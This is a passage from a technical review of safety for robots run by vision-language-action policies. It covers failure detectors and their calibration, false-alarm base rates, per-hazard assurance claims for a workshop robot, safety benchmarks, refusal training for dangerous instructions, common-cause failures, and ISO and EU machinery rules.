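| Warning sign | VQ-BeT | ACT | Diffusion Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often joints reverse direction | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.79 |
| Jerk (how abruptly acceleration changes) | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.41 |
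| Number of speed-limit violations | 0.69 | 0.52 | 0.41 |

Jerk is a useful sign of failure for the discrete policy because its motion becomes uneven as it jumps between tokens. A diffusion policy produces smoother motion, so jerk can stay low even when the policy is moving towards the wrong place. A monitor tuned on one type of policy may therefore be useless on another. Speed violations predicted failure poorly, but a speed limit is still worthwhile because it reduces the harm from a collision.

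The comparison is limited because Gupta ran it in simulation, tested ACT on a different task from the other two, and left out π0 and all other large VLA policies. The scores also cover whole episodes, so some of the direction reversals may have come after the failure they appear to predict. For example, a robot that has dropped its part may twitch back and forth until time runs out.

### Detecting failure from internal features

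*Pre-VLA* (Sun, Guo et al., 2026) checks each action chunk before the robot executes it. A frozen vision-language network processes the images, instruction, joint positions and proposed chunk, and a small network on top estimates whether the chunk is valid. On a test set, Pre-VLA caught 98% of invalid chunks and wrongly rejected 4.9% of valid ones. A chunk counted as invalid if it received a low score based on the rewards and value estimates of a reinforcement-learning program, with penalties for collisions and drops. The 98% therefore measures agreement with that score, and some of the invalid chunks may have been harmless.

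In simulated manipulation tasks, the check raised the average success rate from 30.8% to 37.6%. It also increased the time per decision from 0.61 to 1.10 seconds, mainly because the policy had to generate replacements for rejected chunks.

Other detectors use the policy's internal features. *SAFE* (2025) set the pattern for monitoring many tasks with one detector, and later work often uses it as a baseline. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) combines two scores and raises an alarm if either crosses its threshold. Using both can catch more kinds of failure, but if each score gives false alarms in 5% of successful episodes, the combination may do so in up to 10%. *VLA-FAIL* was tested on six real-world tasks. The older methods it was compared with needed 32 sampled actions per check, which made them too slow for real-time use.

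In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) train a detector, VLA-TuG, to recognize approaching failures. They mark when each failure begins in the training episodes and discard the steps that follow, whereas SAFE's training labels every step of a failed episode as a failure, including the steps before anything went wrong. VLA-TuG reads features from π0.5 or GR00T N1.7 and adds less than a millisecond per step. On unseen tasks, it improved a combined measure of early detection and false alarms by up to 30% over the best earlier learned detector. It also predicts the type of failure, such as a bad grasp, which could help other software choose a correction.

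Most earlier detectors set their threshold using only successful episodes, which limits false alarms but gives no guarantee about missed failures. Podolinsky and colleagues also use labelled failures, and choose a threshold that meets both a false-alarm limit and a minimum rate of early detection at a chosen confidence level. Labelled failures are slow to collect, however. Showing with 95% confidence that a fixed threshold catches at least 90% of failures requires at least 29 recorded failures, even if the detector catches all of them. If 2% of episodes fail, recording 29 failures takes about 1,450 episodes.

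### What breaks a conformal guarantee

Conformal calibration guarantees coverage on average over cases like those in the calibration set, but the cases a robot encounters in operation can differ from them in several ways.

VLA-TuG met both of its limits in every certified run on familiar tasks. On unseen tasks, its false-alarm limit held in only 40% to 86% of certified runs, depending on the setting. For earlier detectors, the limit held in 0% to 21%. *FailureSpot* (2026) also calibrates on successful runs of familiar tasks and tests on unseen ones. The direct fix is to collect new calibration data whenever the tasks, objects or lighting change.

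**Repeated checks.** Suppose a monitor runs once per chunk, or 200 times in a one-minute episode. If each check had a 1% chance of a false alarm and the checks were independent, 87% of successful episodes would contain at least one false alarm. Calibrating on the highest score in each episode solves this, as it does for perception errors. Seo and colleagues use a looser version that ignores a chosen fraction of the highest scores. If that fraction is 10%, an ordinary one-minute episode could still contain 20 false alarms.

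Engineers usually record calibration episodes without the filter. Once the filter starts to override actions, the robot reaches states that the unfiltered policy never visited. Cao and Bansal note that their guarantee can fail for this reason if the calibration data contain no recovery actions. To address this, engineers can freeze the filter and its threshold, then record new episodes with the filter running. If they later adjust the threshold, the robot's behaviour changes again and they need another set of episodes.

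Engineers also can't count false alarms from normal operation, because when an alarm stops the robot, nobody learns whether the episode would have failed. To count them, they could let the robot continue after some alarms in simulation, or in trials where a failure would do no harm.

Cao and Bansal partly avoid the problem by adjusting the threshold during the run, a technique called adaptive conformal inference. After each step, the program updates the miss rate α that it uses to choose the radius:

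new α = old α + λ · (target − miss)

Here "miss" is 1 if the prediction error exceeded the radius and 0 otherwise. A miss lowers α, which enlarges the next radius. With their settings (a target of 20% and λ = 0.05), the share of misses over T steps is at most

0.2 + 17/T

whatever the scene and however often the filter intervenes. After 100 steps, or about seven seconds on their real arm, the limit is 37%, and after 1,000 steps it is 21.7%. The misses could still all occur in the few seconds when the arm is close to a spill.

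Cao and Bansal also cap the radius, because a very large radius would include latent states that could never occur. The cap brings back the assumption that new runs resemble the calibration runs. With their settings on the real arm, the guarantee allows misses in 45% of steps, plus the 17/T term, and covers only 75% of new runs.

### Why most alarms can be false

Even a detector that meets its stated error rates can give mostly false alarms if failures are rare. Suppose a robot fails in 2% of episodes, and its detector catches 90% of failures and raises a false alarm in 5% of successful episodes. In 10,000 episodes:

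| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Episode would fail | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Episode would succeed | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| Total | 670 | 9,330 | 10,000 |

Only 180 of the 670 alarms (27%) are real. If a better policy failed in 0.5% of episodes, the share of real alarms would drop to 8% with the same detector. To make half the alarms real at the original failure rate, the engineers would have to cut the false alarm rate from 5% to 1.8%.

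Pre-VLA's results depend on the base rate in the same way. On its test set, 72% of the rejected chunks were invalid, which implies that about 11% of all chunks were invalid. The share was about 5% in the data from which Sun and colleagues drew their training examples. At that rate, only 51% of the same detector's rejections would be correct.

How much the false alarms matter depends on what an alarm triggers. Generating another chunk takes a fraction of a second, so a robot can tolerate many false alarms if that is all they trigger. If each alarm calls a person over, the staff would make 490 unnecessary visits and soon learn to ignore it. The 20 missed failures matter more when the detector is the only protection.

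### Does the alarm come early enough?

An alarm is useful only if the fallback can finish before the harm occurs. The braking robot from the earlier examples needs half a second to stop from 1 metre per second. If the detector reads the policy's features only when the policy computes a new chunk, up to another half-second can pass before it detects a change. The robot may therefore need a full second of warning.

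Published scores rarely show how far these filters and detectors can be trusted. Podolinsky and colleagues count a detection as early if it comes no later than the start of the failure, so an alarm at the moment the gripper loses its hold counts as a success. Engineers who rely on a particular fallback should count only the alarms that leave enough time for it. The failures in these tests also include stalled progress and missed grasps, so a high detection rate doesn't show that the detector would detect a hand in the robot's path.

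A latent filter can warn of a failure before it happens but too late to prevent it. In the simulation with the three blocks, the value function turned negative at step 14, when the neighbouring blocks began to tip, and the classifier detected the failure only at step 28. By step 14, however, no action could prevent the failure. The filter has to intervene while the value is still positive, so Nakamura and colleagues set its threshold at 0.4 in that task. If the learned value is too high by more than 0.4, the filter intervenes too late.

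Smoothing the sensor data adds further delay. Li's humanoid averages its features over the last ten frames, so at 15 frames a second, images up to two thirds of a second old can weaken the first sign of an obstacle.

The response to an alarm also needs to be safe. If Pre-VLA rejects five action chunks in a row, the robot still executes the one with the highest predicted score. This keeps the task moving, but a verified stop would be better near people. If an alarm can only trigger that stop, even an unreliable detector cannot weaken the stop's guarantee. A learned recovery action can weaken it unless the filter checks the action against the robot's stopping distance, as it does any other command.

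## What safety claim could be made for a deployed robot?

An assurance case is a written argument that connects a safety claim to its evidence and to the assumptions behind that evidence. A single claim can't cover everything a VLA-controlled robot might do, because the evidence ranges from a proof about braking to a count of trials. Engineers need a separate claim for each hazard, and each claim should be only as strong as its evidence.

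An example is a robot arm on a wheeled base that fetches parts in a workshop and hands them to workers. Only trained adults enter, the floor is flat, and no part weighs more than 3 kilograms. A VLA policy commands both the base and the arm. A safety filter with its own computer and laser scanners checks every command and can always stop the robot.

### One claim for each hazard

| Hazard | Strongest support available | Kind of claim |
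|---|---|---|
| Robot hits a person | verified stop with rated sensors | worst case, under stated assumptions |
| Robot moves too fast or leaves its area | speed and position limits in the filter | worst case |
| Robot tips over while braking | verified stop, with limits on load and reach | worst case |
| Gripper pinches a hand during a handover | speed and energy limits | worst case, if the contact model holds |
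| Robot spills a liquid or breaks something fragile | learned filter | measured rate under test conditions |
| Robot misreads an instruction | testing | measured rate for the tested instructions |
| Ordinary motion causes harm because of what the objects are | testing, plus a restricted list of tasks | measured rate for the tested situations |

A sensor is rated when its manufacturer has assessed how often it could fail dangerously without anyone noticing. The rating covers faults in the device but not gaps in its view. For example, a scanner 20 centimetres above the floor detects legs but misses an arm reaching across a bench. The safety case therefore also needs evidence that the scanners cover every approach to the robot.

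The collision claim could be that the robot will stop before anyone walking at up to 1.6 metres per second reaches it. With the delay, braking and sensor error assumed earlier, this requires a separation of 0.93 metres when the robot moves at 0.5 metres per second. The gripper's speed includes the motion of the base, so if the base and the arm each move forward at 0.5 metres per second, the gripper moves at 1 metre per second and the required separation rises to 1.62 metres. The filter must therefore cap the combined speed.

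Hard braking can also tip the robot forward. On a flat floor, it stays upright if its deceleration is below

g · x/h

where g is the acceleration due to gravity, x is the horizontal distance from the front wheels back to the centre of mass, and h is the height of the centre of mass. With x = 0.2 metres and h = 0.8 metres, the limit is 2.45 metres per second squared, so braking at 2 is safe. The filter must also keep the arm from reaching so far forward that x becomes too small.

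A filter with weaker sensing or a weaker fallback supports only a claim about its measured collision rate. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (2026) reports that a filter protecting several parts of the arm cut collisions from 65.6% to 27.3% in a benchmark with moving hazards. The remaining collisions rule out a worst-case claim.

### How often tasks succeed unsafely

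Most robot benchmarks record only whether the robot completed the task. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) also checks whether it did so safely. It tests 24 policies on two simulated benchmarks, LIBERO (tabletop tasks) and RoboCasa-365 (kitchen tasks), against eight kinds of safety rule written in signal temporal logic. The rules include limits of 200 newtons on contact force, 5 millimetres on the movement of objects not involved in the task, and 15 degrees on the tilt of a carried object. A rule applies only where the task allows the robot to obey it, so tilting a bottle to put it in a wine rack is not a violation.

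A policy's success rate is weak evidence of its safety. Fifteen policies completed more than 90% of the LIBERO tasks, yet each broke a safety rule in 18% to 28% of its runs. In the kitchen tasks, 38% to 56% of each policy's successful runs were unsafe. Among five policies tested on the same kitchen scenes, the success rate ranged from 43% to 82%, but the share of runs without a violation was between 49% and 52%.

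Many of these violations would hurt nobody, since pushing a salt shaker by 6 millimetres counts as one, so Fan and colleagues also measured severity. On LIBERO, 7.1% of runs succeeded but included a violation at the most severe level, such as a contact force of 400 newtons or the arm hitting itself. Some tasks may be impossible to complete without breaking a rule. In one kitchen task, moving an object from a drawer to a counter, every policy broke a rule in every successful run.

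In LIBERO runs that exceeded a force limit, the longest stretch above the limit typically lasted a single control step, with little warning beforehand. A monitor triggered by rising force would react too late. This supports limiting the arm's speed and energy before contact, as in the pinching row of the table.

These benchmarks contain no people, and simulated contact forces can be inaccurate. In a trial on a real arm, Fan and colleagues found that 4 of 26 successful runs were unsafe. With so few runs, the true share could be anywhere from about 4% to 35%.

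Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026) included simulated human hands in *LIBERO-Safety* and counted any safety violation as a failed run. They trained eight VLA policies on thousands of collision-free demonstrations. The best overall, π0.5, succeeded in 35% to 89% of runs, depending on task type and difficulty. In the hardest tests of avoiding a hand that holds an object, π0.5 succeeded in 51% of runs and collided in 10%. A conventional motion planner with privileged information from the simulator succeeded 87% of the time without collisions. Geometric methods can thus prevent these collisions if the robot knows where everything is, which is why the assurance case relies on the filter to prevent them.

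### When the danger lies in the relation between objects

*SafeStage* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents 97 simulated tasks in which the most direct way to succeed is unsafe. In one, the robot must move a coffee can onto a plate, but a bottle is standing on the can. If the robot lifts the can straight away, it completes the task but the bottle falls.

Four policies, including π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, completed 34% of runs on average, and 71% of those successes were unsafe. In tasks like the coffee can, where the robot must first make the scene safe, each policy broke the safety rule in 88% to 96% of runs. These figures overstate the rate of unsafe behavior in ordinary work, because Luo and colleagues put a trap in every task. They do show that the policies rarely avoid such traps.

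When Luo and colleagues added the exact precaution to the instruction, such as moving the bottle before the can, the share of runs that were both successful and safe fell from 9.8% to 5.9%, mainly because the policies completed fewer tasks. An operator's written warning therefore can't count as a safety measure in the assurance case unless tests show that the policy follows it.

Software could express some of these relations as geometric constraints. *Grounding Object-to-Object Hazard Reasoning into 3D Risk Fields for Task-Conditioned Safety* (2026) uses a vision-language model to identify which pairs of objects are dangerous together. The system then either rejects the task or restricts where the robot may move the object it holds. The barrier filters described earlier could enforce such a restriction, but the guarantee would depend on the model identifying the hazard.

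### When the same motion is safe or harmful

*HazardArena* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether policies refuse tasks they can physically do. It paired each safe task with a dangerous one that needs nearly the same movement, such as handing a baby a toy and handing a baby a knife. A limit on distance, speed or force can't separate the two tasks, because the arm moves in the same way.

The policy π0 was trained only on safe tasks, then tested on a real arm in 100 trials of each instruction, with harmless stand-ins such as a soft mannequin in place of a baby. Another version was then trained on both safe tasks and examples of refusing.

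| Task | Safe version completed | Dangerous version completed | Dangerous version, after refusal training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand something to a baby | 89% | 82% | 0% |
| Insert something into an outlet | 33% | 25% | 1% |
| Discard a cigarette | 37% | 33% | 0% |
| Mix cleaning products | 29% | 17% | 1% |
| Discard valuables | 42% | 41% | 0% |

Refusal training worked very well here and barely changed the average success rate on safe tasks. But the remaining failures in simulation were mostly in pairs that look and sound alike, so the policy may have learned to recognise certain objects rather than danger in general. Even on the tested tasks, the policy completed a dangerous task in two of 500 trials, so the failure rate could be as high as 1.3% (95% upper confidence bound).

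A low completion rate can also hide dangerous behaviour. Chen and colleagues recorded when the robot reached a point where harm was imminent, even if it then dropped the object. In the simulated outlet task, π0 reached that point in 80% of dangerous runs and 78% of safe ones. Engineers should count these near misses, because a policy with a better grip would turn some of them into accidents.

A separate vision-language model can judge instructions before the robot acts, but it can also miss hazards. In tests by Chen and colleagues, one such model caught every electrical, fire and privacy hazard but none of the threats to property, such as throwing away a wallet. Cui and colleagues gave two robotics models a picture of the scene and asked whether an instruction was safe. When the instructions were most deceptive, the models refused only 20% and 36% of the dangerous ones.

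When a danger has a location, a model can infer from context which area the robot must avoid. *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (Ravichandran, Snyder et al., 2026) presents CORE, a system that does this for mobile robots. CORE recognises that a row of traffic cones closes off an area or that a wet-floor sign makes the surrounding floor dangerous. It marks the area on a map, and a barrier function keeps the robot out.

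In 30 simulated trials, robots were deliberately sent towards areas marked off by cones. An ordinary obstacle filter prevented none of the violations, because the gaps between the cones were physically clear. CORE prevented 28. On a real four-legged robot, it prevented 13 of 15.

Ravichandran and colleagues also derive a guarantee that the robot completes at least 90% of its journeys safely, if their estimate of how reliably the model detects hazards is correct. At 50 journeys a day, this would allow up to five unsafe ones. The model takes 4.1 seconds to analyse an image, during which a robot moving at 0.5 metres per second travels about 2 metres. CORE is therefore useful for avoiding a wet floor seen from a distance, but too slow to protect someone who steps into the robot's path.

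In the workshop, the engineers can reduce the hazards that depend on meaning by restricting what the robot may do. They could have it take tasks from a fixed menu instead of open-ended spoken commands, keep chemicals out of its reach, and put covers on the outlets. Each restriction removes cases that the tests would otherwise have to cover.

### Why testing alone can't support a rare-failure claim

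Suppose the engineers want to claim less than one dangerous failure per million hours. If failures occur independently at a constant rate λ, the number of failure-free hours T that they need follows from the earlier bound for clean trials:

T = ln(20)/λ ≈ 3/λ

so a claim at 95% confidence takes about three million failure-free hours. One robot running day and night would need 342 years. A hundred robots working 16 hours a day would need about five years. If one failure occurred along the way, the total would rise to 4.7 million hours.

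A model update normally restarts the count, so if the model were updated monthly, more than 6,200 robots would each have to work 16 hours a day to finish the test before the next update.

One dangerous failure per million hours is also the upper limit for performance level d, a common reliability grade for machine safety controls in the standard ISO 13849-1. Manufacturers can justify such a figure without three million hours of testing because they can calculate the system's failure rate from failure data for its relays, sensors and processors. No such data exist for the weights of a VLA policy, which is a strong reason to make a simple stopping system responsible for preventing collisions.

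Engineers can test for rare hazards faster by creating the dangerous situation on purpose. Suppose the robot receives a dangerous instruction once in every 1,000 hours. If it obeys fewer than one in 1,000 such instructions, it causes less than one failure per million hours. Supporting that claim with 95% confidence takes 2,995 trials without a failure, which is feasible for a few known hazards. With the 1.3% bound from Chen and colleagues' trials, the same calculation gives an upper bound of 13 failures per million hours. The method requires a reliable estimate of how often the situation occurs and test instructions that resemble the real ones, and it can't cover hazards that nobody thought of.

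### Policies and monitors can fail together

Suppose that in tests the policy drives towards a person in 1% of encounters, and a camera-based monitor misses the person in 1%. Multiplying the rates gives a 0.01% chance that both fail in the same encounter, but this is valid only if one failure doesn't make the other more likely.

If both use the same camera, glare can blind them at the same moment. Say this happens in 0.5% of encounters, and each makes its remaining mistakes independently. Then both fail in

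0.5% + 99.5% × (0.5025%)² ≈ 0.5025%

of encounters, about 50 times the multiplied figure. The policy and the monitor each still fail in 1% of encounters, so testing them separately wouldn't reveal the problem. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. Even if only 2% of each component's failures had a shared cause, both would fail in about 0.03% of encounters, three times the multiplied figure.

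Without evidence about how often the two fail together, the engineers can claim only that the joint failure rate is at most 1%, the lower of the two separate rates. To show that it is below 0.01%, they would need about 30,000 encounters without a joint failure.

A second camera helps if one lens is dirty, but not in darkness or smoke. A laser scanner doesn't depend on the room lights, but it has other weaknesses, such as reflective surfaces. Even different sensors can fail together if they share a power supply, a clock or a map. In an example from Or, a robot's out-of-date map shows a blocked aisle as clear. The policy proposes a shortcut through the aisle, and the low-level controller accepts it because it uses the same map.

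Shared training can also cause the policy and the monitor to fail together. If both use the same vision-language network, both may fail to recognise a person in unusual protective clothing, even with separate cameras. For the workshop robot, the stop should therefore depend on distance measurements from the filter's own scanners, and the assurance case should not rely on the policy's ability to avoid people.

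### What standards and laws require

The main standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218, which ISO revised in February 2025 (ISO, 2025). Part 1 covers the robot, and part 2 covers the finished application. Both are now also European standards, according to IBF Solutions' *New edition of standards for robot safety and collaborative robots*. Part 1 has sections on emergency stops, speed monitoring, limits on stopping time and distance, and detecting faults in safety functions. It also requires a specific method for measuring the robot's stopping time and distance.

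None of the section headings in part 1 mentions AI or learned control. The standard is organised around evidence about the safety functions, whatever software proposes the motion. The workshop's filter fits this structure well, but a policy's success rate has no obvious place in it. The risk assessment must still consider what the robot might do, including under the policy's control. The standard also applies only to workplaces that exclude the public. Its scope excludes consumer products and service robots in places open to the public (ISO, 2025), so the same robot in a home or a shop would need a different standard.

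A two-legged robot, or one that balances on two wheels, would come under ISO 25785-1, a draft standard for industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay upright. In June 2026, ISO listed it as a committee draft under consultation. Its published scope covers all significant hazards of such robots in industrial workplaces but doesn't mention learned policies. Since these robots can fall when they lose power, a safety argument for one must include its balance controller. A separate ISO working draft, on industrial mobile robots that travel on the ground, is a closer match for the workshop's wheeled base.

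*Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that key safety standards lag behind the technology. China has moved faster on humanoids, and its first six national standards for them take effect on 1 April 2027, according to *Beijing Daily* (2026). Unlike ISO 10218, they include minimum levels of competence, such as a 90% success rate in grasping rigid objects and 95% accuracy in extracting information, but these provide little evidence of safety. The standards also recommend a top speed of 0.5 metres per second near people, which a filter can enforce.

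The EU's Machinery Regulation 2023/1230 replaces the Machinery Directive from 20 January 2027 (a date corrected in 2023). It requires an independent body to assess safety components that use machine learning and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". The same rule covers such systems built into a machine, but only if they perform a safety function.

This makes the division between policy and filter legally important for the workshop robot. A conventional stopping system doesn't fall under the rule, and neither does a VLA policy that only proposes motions. If the engineers relied on a learned detector to stop the robot near people, the detector would perform a safety function and could need independent assessment. It is less clear whether a network counts as self-evolving if its weights change only when the developer releases an update.

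The rest of the Regulation still applies to the policy. The manufacturer must assess the risks of the whole machine, including risks from foreseeable changes in self-evolving behaviour. Machines with such behaviour must also stay within their defined task and movement space. A filter can keep the robot within its movement space, but the manufacturer needs evidence about the policy to show that the robot keeps to its task.

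### What to check again after a change

| Evidence | After a model update | With a new tool | At a new site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of the stop | still valid if the filter, its computer and the speed cap are unchanged | repeat with the new mass and reach | check floor grip, slopes and how fast people approach |
| Sensor coverage | check whether new arm positions block a scanner | check whether the tool blocks a scanner | repeat |
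| Learned filter | recalibrate | recalibrate | recalibrate |
| Task and refusal tests | repeat | repeat the affected tasks | repeat with local objects and instructions |

After a model update, the engineers should test dangerous tasks as well as ordinary ones, because an update that raises the success rate may also raise the risk. Chen and colleagues found that policies that became more skilled through training on safe tasks also completed more of the dangerous versions of those tasks. By the end of training, π0 completed 36% of the safe tasks in simulation and 33% of the dangerous ones.

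An update can improve safety too. Fan and colleagues trained π0.5 to prefer the safe run in pairs of successful runs, one safe and one unsafe. The share of runs without a violation rose from 85.0% to an average of 90.8%. Their tests used new starting positions within the same group of tasks, so the engineers would still have to check whether the improvement holds in the workshop.

A new tool can invalidate the proof that the robot stops safely, even if the policy stays the same. Suppose the workshop robot weighs 60 kilograms, and engineers add a 5-kilogram tool, held 0.6 metres ahead of the front wheels at the height of the robot's centre of mass. The centre of mass moves forward to 0.14 metres behind the wheels, and the braking limit falls from 2.45 to 1.7 metres per second squared. Braking at 2 metres per second squared, which was safe before, could now tip the robot over. Braking more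 gently would avoid this, but the filter would have to react earlier. The tool's shape also matters, because a blade can injure someone at a speed at which a rounded gripper is harmless.

At a new site, the objects and their arrangement may affect safety more than how people phrase their requests. *ForesightSafety-VLA* (2026) found that changes to the scene or the camera images reduced safety far more than ordinary changes in wording. In one of Cui and colleagues' tests, rearranging the objects raised π0.5's collision rate from 2.7% to 6.3%, while its success rate fell only from 58% to 56%. Engineers who checked only the success rate could easily miss the increase in collisions.

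These checks are still needed when the manufacturer calls a robot safe for work around people. ISO states that only an application, not a robot by itself, can be validated as collaborative. The same robot with the same weights therefore needs a new assessment when it moves to a workshop with a narrower aisle, a sloping floor or a bench that hides people from its scanners.
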